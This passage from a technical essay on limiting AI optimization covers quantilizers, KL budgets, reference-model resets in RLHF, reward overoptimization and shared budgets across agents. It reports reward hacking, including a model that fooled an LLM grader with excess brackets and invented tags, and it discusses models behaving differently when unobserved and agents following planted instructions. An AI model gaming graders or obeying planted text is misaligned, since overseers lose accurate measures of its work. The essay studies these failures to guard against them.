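Showing that a risk is small takes many trials, even if the base policy behaves the same in tests and in use. If the risk is h per trial, the probability that n trials are all harmless is about e^(−hn), which falls to 5% when hn is 3. So n trials without harm support an upper limit of 3/n on the risk with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million harmless trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application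 to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

In the example, each trial is a series of 1,000 decisions, so the test would take three billion decisions. A confidence level of 95% is also weak for a tolerance of one in 10,000, because a base policy with a risk just above the limit still has nearly a one-in-20 chance of producing a clean record. Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes 9.2 million series.

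The table shows how the size of a clean record limits the total, again with a tolerance of one in 10,000 and 95% confidence.

| Harmless series | Upper limit on h | Total, in nats | Highest success rate if s = 1% | Highest success rate if s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1.2 | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3.5 | 33% | 3.3% |
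| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 4.6 | near 100% | 10% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 6.9 | near 100% | near 100% |

To justify a budget large enough for near-certain success, a tester needs about 3/(τs) harmless series. During those series the base policy completes the task 3/τ times on average, which is 30,000 times here, regardless of s. A one-off task would therefore be completed during testing, long before there were enough harmless series to justify the budget. Testing on this scale makes sense only if the results apply to many different tasks, and then the test series have to be representative of all of them.

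Methods that take less computation exist for harms that someone can specify. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion too small to estimate by plain sampling. Yang and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces the rare event often, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, such as the appearance of a particular token, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy.

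Their models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^−7 fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value. An error of that size is about 2.8 nats, more than half of the example's total. The altered copy may also miss some of the ways the event can happen, which would make the estimate too low.

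Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to the larger number of questions expected in use. They estimate how likely each test question is to elicit a harmful answer, fit a curve to the ten highest estimates, and extend it. They used 100 to 1,000 test questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

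If a catastrophe requires several rare steps in a fixed order, testers can start the agent at each step separately. For a four-step catastrophe, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' formula requires only 532 harmless tests to support a risk of one in a million over 1,000 attempts, provided that each failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the formula requires about 43,000 tests.

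These savings assume that the chance of passing a step in actual use is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this. Suppose that in one session out of 100 some hidden condition lets every attempt succeed. Tests from fresh starts then show a 1% chance for each step, which suggests one in 10,000 for two steps, but the true figure is one in 100. A model that acts differently when it believes nobody is grading it could have such a hidden condition.

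All of these methods need a description of the harm, whereas the quantilizer's bound also covers harms nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this gap with an upper limit on the combined probability of all failure types that testers have not yet seen. The limit depends on how many types testers have seen exactly once, because a large number suggests that more remain unseen. The paper tests the method on samples of 3,000 coding sessions, but a sample of that size cannot support a valid limit below about one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, far above the tolerance in the example.

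### Setting q from the proxy's reliability

Average errors are much easier to measure than rates of catastrophe, and a designer can derive q from them. Suppose that over ordinary decisions the proxy differs from the true value by at most ε on average. The size of the error is a non-negative cost, so under a q-quantilizer it averages at most ε/q. This gives

expected true value ≥ expected proxy − ε/q.

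The designer picks the q that makes the right-hand side largest. If ordinary proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected proxy is 1 − q/2, and the best choice is q = √(2ε). With an average error of 0.02, q is 0.2 and the guaranteed value is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for the base policy. With an average error of 0.005, q falls to 0.1 and the guaranteed value rises to 0.9. The designer can therefore optimize more when there is evidence that the proxy is more accurate. If the evidence also shows where the proxy is least certain, the best rule sometimes discards the top of the ranking as well.

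An estimate of ε can easily miss rare disasters, as can the estimated correlation between proxy and true reward, so this method suits everyday errors. A designer who also worries about catastrophes has to compute a second total from the tolerated risk and use the stricter of the two.

### When a quantilizer gives the best guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when quantilizing beats both plain imitation and plain optimization. Carey models the true value of an action as its proxy score plus a hidden part, which human demonstrations show to be no worse than −k on average. Whether quantilizing beats both alternatives depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

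If hidden losses have no limit but hidden benefits do, some quantilizer gives the best guarantee. When hidden benefits are impossible, its expected true value is at least its expected proxy value minus k/q. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either pure optimization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee, because any other rule could favor actions with hidden losses over the actions whose hidden benefits offset those losses in the demonstrations.

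Even in the favourable case, the required proxy gain can be large. For the clerk with an average hidden loss of $5 per choice, a 0.1-quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation only if the proxy gain exceeds $45 per choice. At q = 0.01, the gain has to exceed $495.

Carey also ran three experiments with altered versions of standard test environments. In the first, a car has to leave a valley, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right, so an optimizer parks on the wrong hill. In the second, the proxy rewards a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an optimizer falls over. In the third, a pinball game, an optimizer traps the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. The quantilizers learned by imitating the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

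The quantilizers did better than the optimizers in all three environments, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot clearly did better than imitating all the demonstrations. On the car and pinball tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task for which the theorems gave any guarantee. Small samples may be part of the reason. The best 1% of demonstrations is about 38 of 3,835 runs for the hopping robot, but only about four of 380 for pinball. Carey also notes that the trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer. The experiments are early evidence that limiting optimization prevents the worst failures, and much weaker evidence that it improves on the demonstrators.

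### Objections to the usefulness of quantilizers

A good guarantee doesn't show that a useful q exists. Suppose that one ordinary action in 10,000 gets the highest scores by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, and the next-highest-scoring 1% of actions are truly excellent. At q = 10%, only a tenth of the agent's choices are excellent. At q = 1%, 99% are excellent and 1% are exploits. At q = 0.01%, they are all exploits. The designer sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising as q falls. If the only high-scoring actions are exploits, no q helps, and the designer needs a different proxy.

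A quantilizer also resembles a maximizer with a narrow output. Pointing to the best of a million random plans takes about 20 bits, so a quantilizer with q set to one in a million is roughly as powerful as a maximizer that can specify only 20 bits of its plan. Anyone who distrusts the maximizer therefore has some reason to distrust the quantilizer. This comparison is fair when the base distribution consists of random plans. It is weaker when the base distribution is human, because the quantilizer then uses its 20 bits to choose among things that people might do, provided the imitation of people stays accurate in unfamiliar situations.

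A quantilizer could also build a maximizer to do its work, but MIRI argues that it will tend not to if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. The cap means that delegation can become at most 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that finding an output in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples from the base model, so 4.6 nats of optimization takes about 100 samples and 13.8 nats takes about a million. The essay concludes that developers would probably do better to train a larger model for longer. A commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems not based on imitation, and that unsafe behaviour in the base distribution matters more than the compute needed for filtering. The commenter also suggests training a new model on the filtered outputs, which would avoid repeating the search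 for every answer.

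## Resetting the reference policy during training

Measuring optimization from an already trained model does not count the optimization that produced that model. Some training methods do this on a smaller scale by replacing the reference policy with a recent version of the model every few hundred steps, so they measure departure from that version instead of the first one.

### How a reset restarts the count

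The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model, usually one already trained on examples of good answers. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model is then trained to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the log ratio of the answer's probability under the language model to its probability under a reference model. Averaged over the language model's answers, this is β times the KL divergence of the language model from the reference. The ideal result is therefore an exponential tilt of the reference, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β) and then normalizes.

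In the simplest arrangement, the reference is the starting model throughout training, and the penalty measures how far the model has moved from it. A reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current model. The penalty then drops to zero, however far the model has already moved, and measures only new movement.

Developers reset the reference because a penalty that keeps growing can dominate the reward and stop progress, and because comparisons with a distant reference become noisy. Some drop the penalty entirely for certain tasks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent training recipes for the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models omit it on tasks where a fixed rule checks the answers.

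### Many mild rounds make one strong round

Let π₀ be the starting model and r the reward model's score. If each round reaches its ideal policy and the next round uses that policy as its reference, then

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β),

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β),

and after k rounds

πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β).

The normalizing constants don't depend on the answer, so they don't affect the result. A single round with penalty β/k has the same ideal policy as k rounds with penalty β, because r divided by β/k is k·r/β. If scores span a range R, the cap on harm rises from e^(R/β) for one round to e^(kR/β) for k. If developers retrain the reward model between rounds, the exponents still add, so k rounds are equivalent to one round on the average of the k rewards with penalty β/k.

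Suppose the starting model gives one kind of flawed answer once in 10,000 times. The reward model scores it one point too high and scores all other answers equally. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by e, or about 2.7.

| After round | Probability of the flawed answer | KL of that round | Sum of the rounds' KLs | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
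| 5 | 1.5% | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.12 | 0.36 | 5.7 |

No single round looks alarming, and the KL divergences from the ten rounds add up to about a third of a nat. But the final model gives the flawed answer more than two thirds of the time, exactly as often as it would after one round with β = 0.1.

The sum of the rounds' KLs is lower than the KL from the starting model because each round's KL is averaged over the answers the model gives after that round. In the early rounds, the flawed answer is so rare that its growth hardly affects the average. The KL from the starting model is averaged over the final model's answers, most of which are flawed, so it gives that early growth much more weight. The KLs of successive decisions can be added to get the KL of a whole history, but these rounds all change the same decision.

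The log ratios for any given answer add up exactly across rounds. In the example, each round contributes at most one nat for the flawed answer, and the ten rounds total 8.8 nats. Adding up each round's largest log ratio therefore gives a valid limit, but adding up the KLs does not.

If scores are normally distributed under the starting model with a standard deviation of 1, each round has a KL of 1/(2β²), but k rounds together have a KL of k²/(2β²). At β = 2, ten rounds of 0.125 nats each move the model 12.5 nats from where it started, which is ten times the 1.25 nats found by adding up the rounds.

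### How true reward changes with distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how far a model can move before optimization does harm. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold rewards, as the truth. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences and optimized a language model against each one.

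The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gain followed

d · (u − v·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d · (u − v·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where u and v are constants fitted to each proxy. Larger proxies and more preference data postponed or softened the fall. Gao and colleagues had settled on the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

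They also applied the second curve to repeated rounds with fresh human feedback. If u and v stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k give a total gain of

d · (u − v·ln d + v·ln k).

In the normal example above, the distances add exactly, so the best gain from k rounds is k times the best gain from one, with k² times the KL. Gao and colleagues expected this to fail beyond some number of rounds but left it to others to test.

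*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's verdicts replaced gold rewards, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K,

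gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K follows from the same inequality that limits light-tailed costs under a KL budget. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. At best, the policy picks the top answer among roughly 2pM random draws, and the average of that maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm.

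Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons could support a useful KL budget of at most 7.1 nats, and 300,000 comparisons at most 13.3 nats. KL beyond these limits cannot raise the upper bound on the gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects the gold reward, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward rose almost in proportion to √(ln M). When the preference labels had no noise, this formula explained 97–99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

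Repeated resets are a problem because the KL can grow much faster than the useful budget. Ten rounds with equal amounts of new data add at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the useful budget, but in the normal example, ten rounds with resets multiply the KL by 100. The theorem doesn't strictly cover repeated feedback, because it assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose which answers to compare.

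### Four rounds of human-feedback training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues had left undone. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model against reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

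In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below zero. The best procedure restarted every round from the original model and trained the new reward model on all the preferences collected so far. By the fourth round, the gold reward under this procedure stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

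Restarting from the original model is the opposite of a reference reset because it undoes the model's departure, so a count of zero is correct. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the latest model, so that each new round began far from the original. That model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A comparison run that sampled preferences the same way but used restarts improved every round. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters worked better than continuing from the latest model, but it could not rescue runs that had gone badly wrong.

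These results contradict a simple reading of the formula for k rounds, in which continuing from the latest model should multiply the gain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to continuation, because Wolf and colleagues trained past the peak within a round, while the formula's best case stops each round at its peak. They conclude that early stopping matters more when later rounds build on earlier ones. Their penalty was also only 0.0001, too weak to restrain the model much. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of starting a round from a damaged model than about the effect of moving the penalty's reference.

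### Evidence in favour of resets

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) report that updating the reference model during training can reduce overoptimization. They tested this with DPO and two related methods, which train on fixed preference pairs without a separate reward model. They either blended the policy's current parameters into the reference at every step or replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy at fixed intervals.

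Regularly copying the trained policy into the reference raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7% with DPO, from 14.4% to 28.1% with IPO, and only from 14.2% to 16.5% with KTO. In a smaller model, reference updates made little difference to quality while KL from the original model was low. At higher KL, models trained with the updates scored better than models trained without them at the same KL. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not achieve the same results.

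Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a fixed reference leaves the DPO objective nearly flat late in training, so the model can't easily reverse an earlier fall in the probability of good answers. Updating the reference restores the curvature, but updating too often does harm. On a summarization task, copying the current model into the reference every 512 steps won 47% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 42%, but copying it every 64 steps won 30% and lost 60%. GPT-4 judged all these comparisons, so the results may partly reflect its preferences.

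Ackermann and colleagues tested the β/k argument directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the truth. One run kept the reference fixed with β = 0.06, and the other reset it every 200 steps with β = 0.3. By the derivation, the second run should match the first after about five rounds. After 1,200 steps, the learned reward was similar in both runs, but the gold reward was much higher in the run with resets.

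If both runs had reached the ideal tilt, their gold rewards would have matched too, so they must have ended at different policies that the reward model scored about equally. The β/k derivation describes where training would end if every round were perfect, but in practice the result evidently also depends on the route training takes.

With the best β for each method, resets raised the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, according to the gold model. Two of the other three models also improved, and the third went from 82.5% to 82.0%. For the 1-billion-parameter model, no constant β with a fixed reference did as well as resetting. Lowering β to β/i in round i, which has the same ideal policy as resetting, helped, but not as much as resetting did.

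Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to sharp peaks in the learned reward, where a slight change to an answer changes its score a lot. If truly similar answers are about equally good, the scores on such a peak must be partly wrong. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to move a model from sharp peaks towards flatter regions, but mostly after the score has stopped rising.

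Their measurements fit this account. After each reset, the gradient's size jumped and the learned reward rose quickly. Then the gradient, the sharpness of the peak, and the reward model's error on the policy's current answers all shrank. The next round therefore started where the reward model was more accurate, and the new reference kept the policy near that region, which a lower or falling β with the old reference doesn't do.

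The supporting theory assumes continuous actions with a meaningful distance between them, which text lacks. A reward model could also be wrong over a broad, flat region, and then flatness would not help detect the error. Resets also don't always improve results. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge, a fixed reference beat resets for two of three model sizes, and for the largest its win rate was 52.8%, against 49.2% for resets. When Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference in DPO, results changed by less than two points in either direction, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues report gains.

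### Anchoring to the first model

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same accumulation for image generators, calls it accumulated tilting, and treats it as a danger. With enough rounds, the model produces only the highest-scoring images, whatever the scoring program rewards.

In one experiment, the reward measured whether a program could read the requested text in an image. When the reference followed the current model quickly, the reward rose faster, but the KL divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the images degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds. An averaged reference, which follows the model gradually, slows this process but does not stop it.

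Their remedy keeps the moving reference and adds a second penalty for KL from the original model. The effect is easy to calculate in the ideal case, although Zhu and colleagues don't give this calculation. Let the moving penalty have strength β and the fixed one strength γ, and write the policy after round i as π₀ · exp(tᵢ·r), up to a constant. The best policy for both penalties then has

tᵢ = (1 + β·tᵢ₋₁)/(β + γ).

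Without an anchor (γ = 0), t grows by 1/β every round, but an anchor makes t approach 1/γ without exceeding it, regardless of the number of rounds or the size of β. In the earlier example, an anchor with γ = 0.25 would limit the flawed answer to 0.54% of all answers, instead of the 69% it reached after ten rounds.

The full method, which also changes the training objective and strengthens the anchor for high-scoring images, made 92% of the text readable, up from 59% for the original model. Its score on ImageReward, a separate measure of human preference, stayed at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, reached 97% readable text, but its ImageReward score fell to −0.81. The two methods differ in more than the anchor, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the anchor's effect, but adding the anchor to DiffusionNFT also preserved image quality while keeping the reward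 high.

The language-model and image results are compatible because Ackermann and colleagues used a large β, a limited number of resets and enough steps per round for the model to settle, while the images collapsed when the reference moved quickly. Resets can make each round safer, but only an anchor or a fixed number of rounds limits how far the policy moves in total.

### What total KL can and cannot predict

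KL divergence from the first model measures how far training has moved a model, including movement that the penalty no longer counts after a reset. It is much less reliable for judging how much damage that movement has done.

Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization, and they advised against using KL to compare methods. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the best procedure had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats of KL, but in the idealized model its 4,000 comparisons could support a useful budget of only about 9 nats. Most of the policy's movement was probably irrelevant to the reward.

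The damage also depends on the proxy. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, starting from 37.5% accuracy. When a fixed rule checked the answers, accuracy rose to 72.9% without any penalty and 72.4% with a KL penalty, so removing the penalty did no harm. When a small language model graded the answers instead, accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty but rose to 55.5% with one. In similar runs with a smaller model, the trained model fooled the grader with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. Penalizing the size of the gradient, with no limit on KL, raised accuracy under the same grader to 67.8%.

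A high total therefore means that the worst-case limit has become too loose to help, but it does not show that the model has become worse. Checking whether it has requires testing the model's true quality during training, because the learned reward can look the same in a good run and a bad one.

Developers can use one reference model in the training objective and another to track total optimization. They can reset the training reference whenever doing so improves training, as long as they keep a copy of the original model and measure every later version against it.

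## Deciding what counts against the total

Selection can enter after training as well as during it. An operator may draw several answers from a trained model and keep the best, rewrite its prompt until the scores improve, or run a thousand copies of it. A limit on total departure from the base policy holds only if the total includes all of these. Other steps add nothing to the total, and counting them would waste the budget.

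### Processing outputs and selecting among them

As in the reuse of a test set, processing private outputs is free if it never touches the data again. Optimizing rules have a similar property. Suppose a program turns each letter a that a q-quantilizer writes into a French translation g(a). The harm from the translation is still a non-negative cost that depends on a, so

expected harm of g(a) under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of g(a) under the base.

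The translation uses none of the budget, but both sides of the comparison now include it. The designer therefore has to trust the base policy's letters both before and after translation.

Ranking by the proxy fails this test. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer produces ten outputs and an operator keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If we treat the ranking as processing, the bound compares the result with the best of ten outputs from the base policy, which is already an optimized choice. Compared with the base policy, the quantilizer makes an output up to 10 times as likely, and keeping the best of ten makes it up to 10 times as likely again, for a total factor of 100, or 4.6 nats. If the base policy is the clerk with an average hidden loss of $5 per choice, the guaranteed limit on that loss rises from $50 to $500.

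*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for best-of-n at every Rényi order. Every output the quantilizer keeps has the same log ratio, so these limits add to the quantilizer's 2.3 nats.

| Measure | 0.1-quantilizer | Keeping the best of its ten outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
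| Rényi, order 10 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Max-divergence | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

A 0.01-quantilizer has the same factor of 100 as taking the best of ten outputs from a 0.1-quantilizer, and its average proxy score is slightly higher. If ordinary proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are 0.995 and 0.991. An operator who plans to filter the outputs could lower q instead and record the change.

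Choosing among n outputs adds at most ln n to the total, and less if the chosen output was already likely. An output with base probability b appears among n draws with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, so its log ratio is at most ln((1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/b), as Beirami and colleagues note. With ten draws and a base probability of 30%, this limit is 1.2 nats instead of 2.3, however the operator chooses among the draws.

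When outputs tie, further selection can add nothing to the total. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer that divides probability among tied outputs in proportion to their base probabilities. If the proxy is a pass-or-fail test that a fifth of ordinary outputs pass, the 0.1-quantilizer makes each passing output five times as likely, a log ratio of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Ranking ten of its outputs by the same test changes nothing, because all ten pass.

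A human reviewer who rejects outputs is also selecting among them. If the reviewer rejects 20% of outputs and the agent draws again each time, the remaining outputs become 1.25 times as likely, which adds 0.22 nats to the total. If the agent does nothing after a rejection, no output becomes more likely, and the review adds nothing to the total as long as doing nothing is harmless.

Selection can add to privacy loss too, but by a different rule, because only an optimization budget compares searching with not searching. *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Accounting across Interactive Computations* (2023) reports that running m algorithms, each with limit ε, and releasing only the highest-scoring result can cause a privacy loss of up to mε. If the analyst accepts a small δ, the loss is within a constant factor of ε · ln(1/δ), however large m is. *Private Selection from Private Candidates*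 (2018) gives procedures that limit the loss to 3ε, or nearly 2ε with a more complicated algorithm. The simpler one stops the search at a random time. Random stopping doesn't help an optimizer, because the cap on its log ratio is then the logarithm of the average number of draws.

### Separate domains

If a hospital runs one query with ε = 0.1 in each of 100 wards, and every patient is in exactly one ward, the total privacy loss is 0.1 instead of 10, because each record affects only one answer. This rule is called parallel composition. If the queries have different values of ε, the total is the largest of them.

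Whether the rule holds depends on what counts as a neighbouring dataset. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual et al., 2023) shows that it holds when neighbours differ by an added or removed record, but can fail when they differ by a changed one. If neighbours always have the same number of records, a hospital can publish its exact patient count without using any of the privacy budget, because the count is the same for both datasets. But if each ward publishes its exact count, moving one patient to another ward changes two of the counts, and no finite ε bounds the resulting privacy loss.

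For optimization, harms take the place of records. Suppose an agent works in several domains, and let B_d be the limit on its log ratio in domain d and h_d the base policy's expected harm there. The domains are separable if they meet two conditions:

- Every harm depends on what happens in a single domain, so the total harm is a sum over domains.
- Events in one domain don't affect how the world responds, or how the base policy would act, in another.

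The earlier bound for harms that simply add then applies, with a separate limit for each domain:

expected harm ≤ sum over d of e^(B_d) · h_d,

which is at most the largest of the factors times the base policy's total expected harm. The optimizer may even use what it learns in one domain to choose in another, because the limit in each domain holds whatever it has learned.

Suppose an agent handles purchasing, staff rotas and customer letters. It is allowed 3 nats in each domain, and the base policy has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in each. If the domains are separable, the agent's total risk is at most 20 times three in a million, or 6 in 100,000. If the catastrophe requires a combination of actions in all three domains, and the base policy produces that combination three times in a million, the log ratios add up to 9 nats. The risk can then be about 8,100 times the base risk, so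 the guaranteed limit is 2.4%.

Tasks that look separate are often connected. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. Reading files and sending emails may each be harmless, but together they leak the certificate. Dividing the work by session doesn't prevent this, because an agent's memory can carry data from one session into another. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) conclude in *Agents That Know Too Much* that an agent's privacy is a property of its whole execution, including the queries it writes and the tools it calls. The same reasoning applies to other harms that agents cause through several steps.

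If domains interact only through states that a model can describe, the designer can instead use a quantilal policy, the method described in *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs*.

### Several agents and copies

Limiting each agent separately can still leave them a large combined effect. If 50 agents each have a budget of 1 nat, a joint history can become up to e^50 times as likely as it would be under the base policy, even if the agents don't communicate. Copies that optimize the same proxy tend to shift their behavior in the same direction, and a harm may depend on how many of them do.

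In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulates a case in which the damage is financial. Fifty purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company's limit on total exposure is $250,000 a day. A price alert gives all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its individual check, yet total exposure exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. The individual checks were enough with ten agents, but with 1,000 the exposure reached 48 times the limit.

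Records of real agents support the assumption that they react alike. Mohammadi examined 38,452 runs from two public benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, on average 84% took the same kind of external action.

A limit on one agent is also weaker than it looks when other agents influence what it sees. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a privacy version of this in *Big Bird*, which studies the W3C Attribution API, a draft web standard that lets advertisers measure whether advertisements lead to purchases. Each browser keeps a separate privacy budget for every advertiser. But one advertiser's private results can influence its bids, which affect which advertisements a user sees, and the user's reactions become data for other advertisers. Even without collusion, one advertiser's results can then reveal more than its budget allows,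 by an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of other advertisers.

An agent with a small budget can work in a world that other optimizing agents have already changed. The agent's total measures how its choices differ from the base policy's in the situations it meets, but those situations might never have arisen if every agent had followed the base policy.

The remedy is a shared account for all agents whose actions can combine. Agents that act at the same time must not use the same remaining budget twice, so Mohammadi's system reserves an amount before each action and confirms or cancels the reservation afterwards. For an optimization budget, an agent could reserve the largest log ratio its next choice might have, then replace it with the actual log ratio once it has chosen. Reserving and confirming took only 2.6 microseconds in Mohammadi's test, although the test ran in memory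 on a single machine.

### What deployed privacy budgets reveal

A budget that renews has no overall limit. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out how Apple collected data such as emojis and new words from its users' devices in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). The software added noise to each item before sending it, with an ε of 1 or 2 per item. It tracked a separate balance for each kind of data and increased most of these balances every day. Unused allowance carried over, so someone who sent no emojis for 20 days could then send 20 within two days.

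For the four kinds of data that Apple first announced, these settings permitted a total ε of 16 per day, with no lifetime maximum. In practice the figure was 6 on Macs and 14 on iPhones, because some features existed only on the phones. Over a year, the permitted total adds up to 5,840.

Better composition theorems would not make such totals meaningful. If someone sends one emoji a day at ε = 1, the basic total after a year is 365. Even if each report works like randomized response, the average total loss is about 169. A habit that shows up every day loses the protection that each emoji has on its own. Apple attached no user or device identifiers to the reports, which may help in practice, but the composition total does not account for that.

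Apple also didn't publish the settings and could change them without telling anyone. Tang and colleagues found that a test version of the next iPhone software raised the daily allowance by at least 29.

For an optimizing agent, renewing the budget has the same effect as resetting the reference model during training. A budget of 5 nats a day allows 1,825 nats in a year. Renewal is safe only if days are separable, as domains can be, so that no harm depends on actions from more than one day. A permanent limit, however, eventually stops useful work. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, resetting the budget in each of three periods let through 72% of an attack spread over all three. A single limit across all three periods either stopped the work or had no effect.

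A shared budget has a different weakness, because one participant can use it up. Tholoniat and colleagues describe a malicious website that sends a visitor's browser through a chain of fake sites that each request a measurement. With their default settings, the shared budget is 8 and each site may spend 1, so eight fake sites can exhaust it in a single visit, after which honest advertisers receive empty reports.

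Tholoniat and colleagues' system, Big Bird, limits how much of the shared budget each site can use and how many new sites can start drawing on it as a result of one user action, such as a click. An attacker therefore needs real visitors as well as cheap domain names. The researchers simulated attacks using records of real advertising traffic from about 1.4 million devices.

| Setting | Median error of honest measurements |
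|---|---|
| No attack | 5.2% |
| Attack, shared budget without quotas | 48.5% |
| Attack, shared budget with quotas | 5.5% |
| Attack by someone who knows every device's remaining quotas | 28.6% |

Quotas that were too small raised the error to 14.0% even without an attack, and when the quotas were too large, the error under attack was about 20%. The draft standard has since adopted Big Bird's method.

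An attacker could exhaust a shared optimization budget in a similar way, for example by planting text that leads one agent to make many unusual choices. The other agents would then have to follow the base policy, which keeps the guarantee but loses the benefit of optimizing. Setting smaller budgets within the total reduces this risk. When Mohammadi gave a misbehaving group of agents its own smaller budget, the share of another group's work that went through rose from 48% to 89%.

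### Budgets that count harm

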